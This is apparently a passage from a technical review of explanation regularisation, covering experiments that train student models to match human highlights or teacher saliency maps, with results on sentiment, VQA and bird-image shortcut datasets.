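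A general list of sentiment words worked nearly as well as highlights for each text, giving 94.3 per cent on the longer film reviews and 94.7 on Yelp. Such a list can't identify "they couldn't be more wrong" as the decisive phrase in a review. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from learning which words usually express sentiment rather than which words decided a particular case.

Joshi and colleagues also used IMDb reviews that people had rewritten to reverse the verdict. The share of reviews for which the student judged both versions correctly rose from 73.9 to 81.3 per cent. This may not mean that the student relied more on the changed words, because errors fell by similar proportions on the original reviews (26 per cent) and the rewritten ones (29 per cent).

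These figures are averages over only three seeds, and without a target the results on the longer film reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, ran a very similar experiment with 15 seeds, measuring F1 instead of accuracy. They found a gain of 2.1 points on the longer film reviews, compared with Joshi and colleagues' 6.3, and 0.7 points on Yelp, compared with 2.7. Even the 2.1-point gain is uncertain, with a standard error of about 1.3. Ferreira and colleagues point out that much of the average gain comes from fewer runs generalising badly.

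### Random and irrelevant targets

A shuffled target hurt performance in the sentence-pair experiment, and random highlights slightly hurt the BERT student's performance on IMDb. In visual question answering, random targets have worked as well as real ones.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, studied two methods, HINT and SCR, which use image regions that people marked as relevant to a question. Both methods train the student so that the gradients of its answer, rather than its attention weights, are larger for those regions. In the test data, VQA-CPv2, the common answers to each type of question differ from those in the training data, so a student that guesses from the question alone does badly.

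For the irrelevant target, Shrestha and colleagues inverted the human scores, so that the regions people had ignored got the highest values. Test accuracy was (in per cent):

| Target | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Regions people marked | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random regions, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random regions, new in every epoch | 48.1 | 49.2 |

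A random target makes it possible to split the gain into two parts:

$$A_{\text{real}}-A_{\text{none}}=(A_{\text{real}}-A_{\text{random}})+(A_{\text{random}}-A_{\text{none}})$$

Part of the total gain comes from the content of the target and the rest from having a penalty at all. For HINT, the content accounts for 0.1 of the 8.1 gain and having a penalty for the other 8.0. For the sentence pairs in SNLI, the content added 0.67 but having a penalty took away 0.27, so the total gain of 0.40 understates the effect of the content.

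Shrestha and colleagues think the penalties worked by making the student rely less on which answers were common in training. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0 per cent to between 70 and 76. To test this, they dropped the image regions and added a loss term that pushed the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying this term to a fixed 1 per cent of the training data gave a test accuracy of 48.9 per cent. On VQAv2, where the common answers are the same in training and testing, HINT with human regions lowered accuracy from 64.4 to 61.3 per cent.

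When irrelevant targets also raise accuracy, higher accuracy isn't evidence that the student uses the marked regions. The real target can still affect the student, however. On VQAv2, HINT scored about 2 points higher with human regions than with random ones. Students trained on human regions were also more often sensitive to a relevant region when they answered correctly, though HINT's student still lacked this sensitivity for 70 per cent of its correct answers.

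Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, reply that the usual experiments give these methods little chance to work. The student sees a list of objects from a detector instead of the image, and the detector often misses or mislabels the object the question is about. If a cow is missing from the list, the student can't learn to rely on it. In GQA, another set of questions about images, the list contained everything relevant for only 30 per cent of the training questions.

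Reich and Schultz therefore corrected the objects in the training data and tested the students only on questions for which the detector had found everything relevant. One of their methods, AttAlign, is a form of attention regularisation that uses cosine similarity in place of the KL divergence. On test questions with a different distribution of answers, accuracy was (in per cent):

| Training data | No target | AttAlign |
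|---|---|---|
| Detector's objects, cues matched by position | 55.9 | 55.3 |
| Corrected objects, cues matched by position | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| Corrected objects, cues matched by position and identity | 62.5 | 66.2 |

Matching by position often marks the wrong object because objects overlap. Better cues raised the gain from 1.5 to 3.6 points with the same objects and the same penalty, which is good evidence that the target's content mattered here. The content made no difference on VQA-CPv2, so it doesn't explain the eight-point gains there. The better cues depend on corrections that are available only when someone has annotated every relevant object.

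### Reliance measured by another method

A target can improve a student through its content without making the student rely more on the highlighted words. Earlier studies usually checked whether attention had moved towards the highlights, which is what the penalty trains for. Ferreira and colleagues also scored the words with attribution methods not used in training.

They measured how well each method's scores picked out the highlighted words in SST, using AUC on a scale where 50 is chance. Rollout traces attention back through all the layers. ALTI and DecompX also trace contributions through the layers, but take account of the vectors as well as the attention weights. The columns after the first show students trained with an ordinary attention penalty and with two stricter versions:

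| Scoring method | No target | Attention penalty | Attention, strict | Rollout, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer's attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 87.6 | 63.2 |
| Rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 28.2 | 89.1 |
| Gradient × input | 50.7 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 58.5 | 58.4 | 57.6 | 76.9 |

The ordinary penalty raised the score for attention from 35.6 to 78.6, but of the other methods' scores, only ALTI's changed noticeably. Ferreira and colleagues looked at each layer separately and found that only the top layer agreed better with the highlights. The student had apparently satisfied the penalty there, while its lower layers still drew information from much the same words as before.

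None of these methods measures reliance perfectly. They give the same untreated student scores from 27.9 to 59.0, and rollout may be insensitive to a change in one layer out of many. But if the student had come to depend on the highlighted words, gradient × input and DecompX should have shown some of that change. A deletion test would make the case stronger.

Applying the penalty to rollout instead of the last layer's attention did almost nothing at first. The score for rollout itself rose only from 27.9 to 28.7, because Ferreira and colleagues chose λ for good classification, and larger values made classification worse. They then turned the penalty into a constraint:

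$$\min_\theta L_{\text{class}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{expl}}(\theta)\le b$$

Here *L*(expl) is the difference between the scores and the highlights. The strict versions in the table set the bound *b* close to the lowest *L*(expl) that a student reached when it trained on *L*(expl) alone. The strict attention student still changes little when measured by most other methods, but the strict rollout student changes by all of them. Training can therefore increase a student's reliance on what it attends to, but a penalty on the last layer's attention is a poor way to do it.

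The students that relied more on the highlighted words were worse classifiers. Their F1 scores were (in per cent):

| Test reviews | No target | Attention penalty | Rollout, strict | Gradient × input, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (same as training) | 94.4 | 94.3 | 91.1 | 91.6 |
| Longer film reviews | 91.0 | 93.1 | 89.6 | 75.8 |
| Yelp | 94.4 | 95.1 | 92.4 | 89.0 |
| IMDb | 91.2 | 91.9 | 89.2 | 83.4 |
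| Amazon | 83.9 | 84.1 | 81.4 | 80.0 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that greater reliance on the highlighted words doesn't seem to cause the gains on unfamiliar reviews. The table supports this, since the students that improved on those reviews show little extra reliance, and none of the students with extra reliance improved. The table is weaker evidence that reliance harms robustness. The strict rollout student lost 3.3 points on SST and only 1.5 to 2.5 on the unfamiliar sets, so it was a worse classifier overall, not a less robust one. The strict gradient student did lose more on unfamiliar reviews, but its results on the longer film reviews varied enormously between seeds. A milder constraint might also have increased reliance with smaller losses. All of these results come from one pretrained model and one task.

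A student with a single attention layer has fewer ways to get around the penalty. Nguyen and colleagues trained BiLSTMs with such a layer on human highlights. Performance did not fall on hate speech or restaurant reviews, but it did on the sentence pairs, where BERT had improved. They attribute the fall to the annotation instructions, which led annotators to leave out words that the two sentences share. BERT may have escaped the damage because nine of its twelve last-layer heads were not penalised, and because its target also included words from the written explanations. However, unpenalised heads also let a student go on relying on words outside the target.

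Nguyen and colleagues also show that attention can resemble human highlights without any information from people. A penalty that concentrated attention on fewer words improved the match with the highlights on all three datasets. When they made the penalty too strong, one student attended only to "with" in a premise and "rug" in the hypothesis, and F1 on the sentence pairs fell from about 0.815 to 0.793.

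### A planted shortcut

The clearest evidence that a student can adopt a teacher's reasons comes from matching explanations instead of attention weights. *Good Teachers Explain* (Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) tested this with photographs of birds. In the training set, every land bird appears against land and every water bird against water, so the background predicts the label perfectly. The teacher, a convolutional network, had been guided to focus on the bird. The test photographs reverse the backgrounds, so a student that relies only on the background scores 0%, and random guessing scores 50%.

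The students learned from the teacher's soft targets, with or without an extra term:

$$L=L_{\text{KD}}+\lambda\big(1-\cos(E_T,E_S)\big)$$

*E*ₜ and *E*ₛ are the teacher's and the student's GradCAM maps for the teacher's answer. GradCAM adds up the channels of a late layer, weighting each one by how strongly it affects the answer. Unlike a plain activation map or an attention weight, it therefore reflects some of what the network does with the information afterwards. On the reversed photographs, the results were (in per cent):

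| Student | Accuracy, soft targets only | Accuracy, with maps | Agreement, soft targets only | Agreement, with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 20.5 | 32.2 | 55.5 | 64.4 |
| EfficientNet | 27.5 | 37.8 | 59.0 | 68.7 |
| MobileNet | 22.3 | 36.0 | 57.0 | 68.2 |
| ShuffleNet | 23.1 | 37.0 | 57.1 | 68.6 |

Matching the maps helped all four students by 10 to 14 points, but they still got most of the photographs wrong, so the background continued to decide most of their answers. The teacher itself was right only 61.2 per cent of the time, which means that much of the agreement consists of shared mistakes. Because there are only two possible answers, the share of photographs that both networks get right follows from the other figures:

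$$P(\text{both right})=\tfrac12\,(\text{agreement}+A_S+A_T-1)$$

*A*ₛ and *A*ₜ are the accuracies of the student and the teacher. For ConvNeXt with soft targets only, this gives ½(0.555 + 0.205 + 0.612 − 1) = 0.186 of all the photographs, or 30 per cent of those the teacher got right. With the maps, the share is 47 per cent. Across the four students, the maps raise it from 30–39 per cent to 47–55 per cent, so where the teacher was right despite the background, the students now are too about half the time.

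The comparison slightly favours the maps, because Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tried more settings for them than for soft targets alone, and chose each method's settings on validation photographs that included reversed backgrounds. That advantage probably doesn't explain gains this large in four different designs. But a control with maps from other photographs is needed to show how much of the gain depends on marking where the bird is in each photograph. If most birds are near the middle, a map that always marked the middle might also help.

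The same test would suit attention regularisation, with a vision transformer as the student and a penalty on its last layer's CLS attention. The results of Ferreira and colleagues suggest that such a student might attend to the bird and still base its answer on the background.
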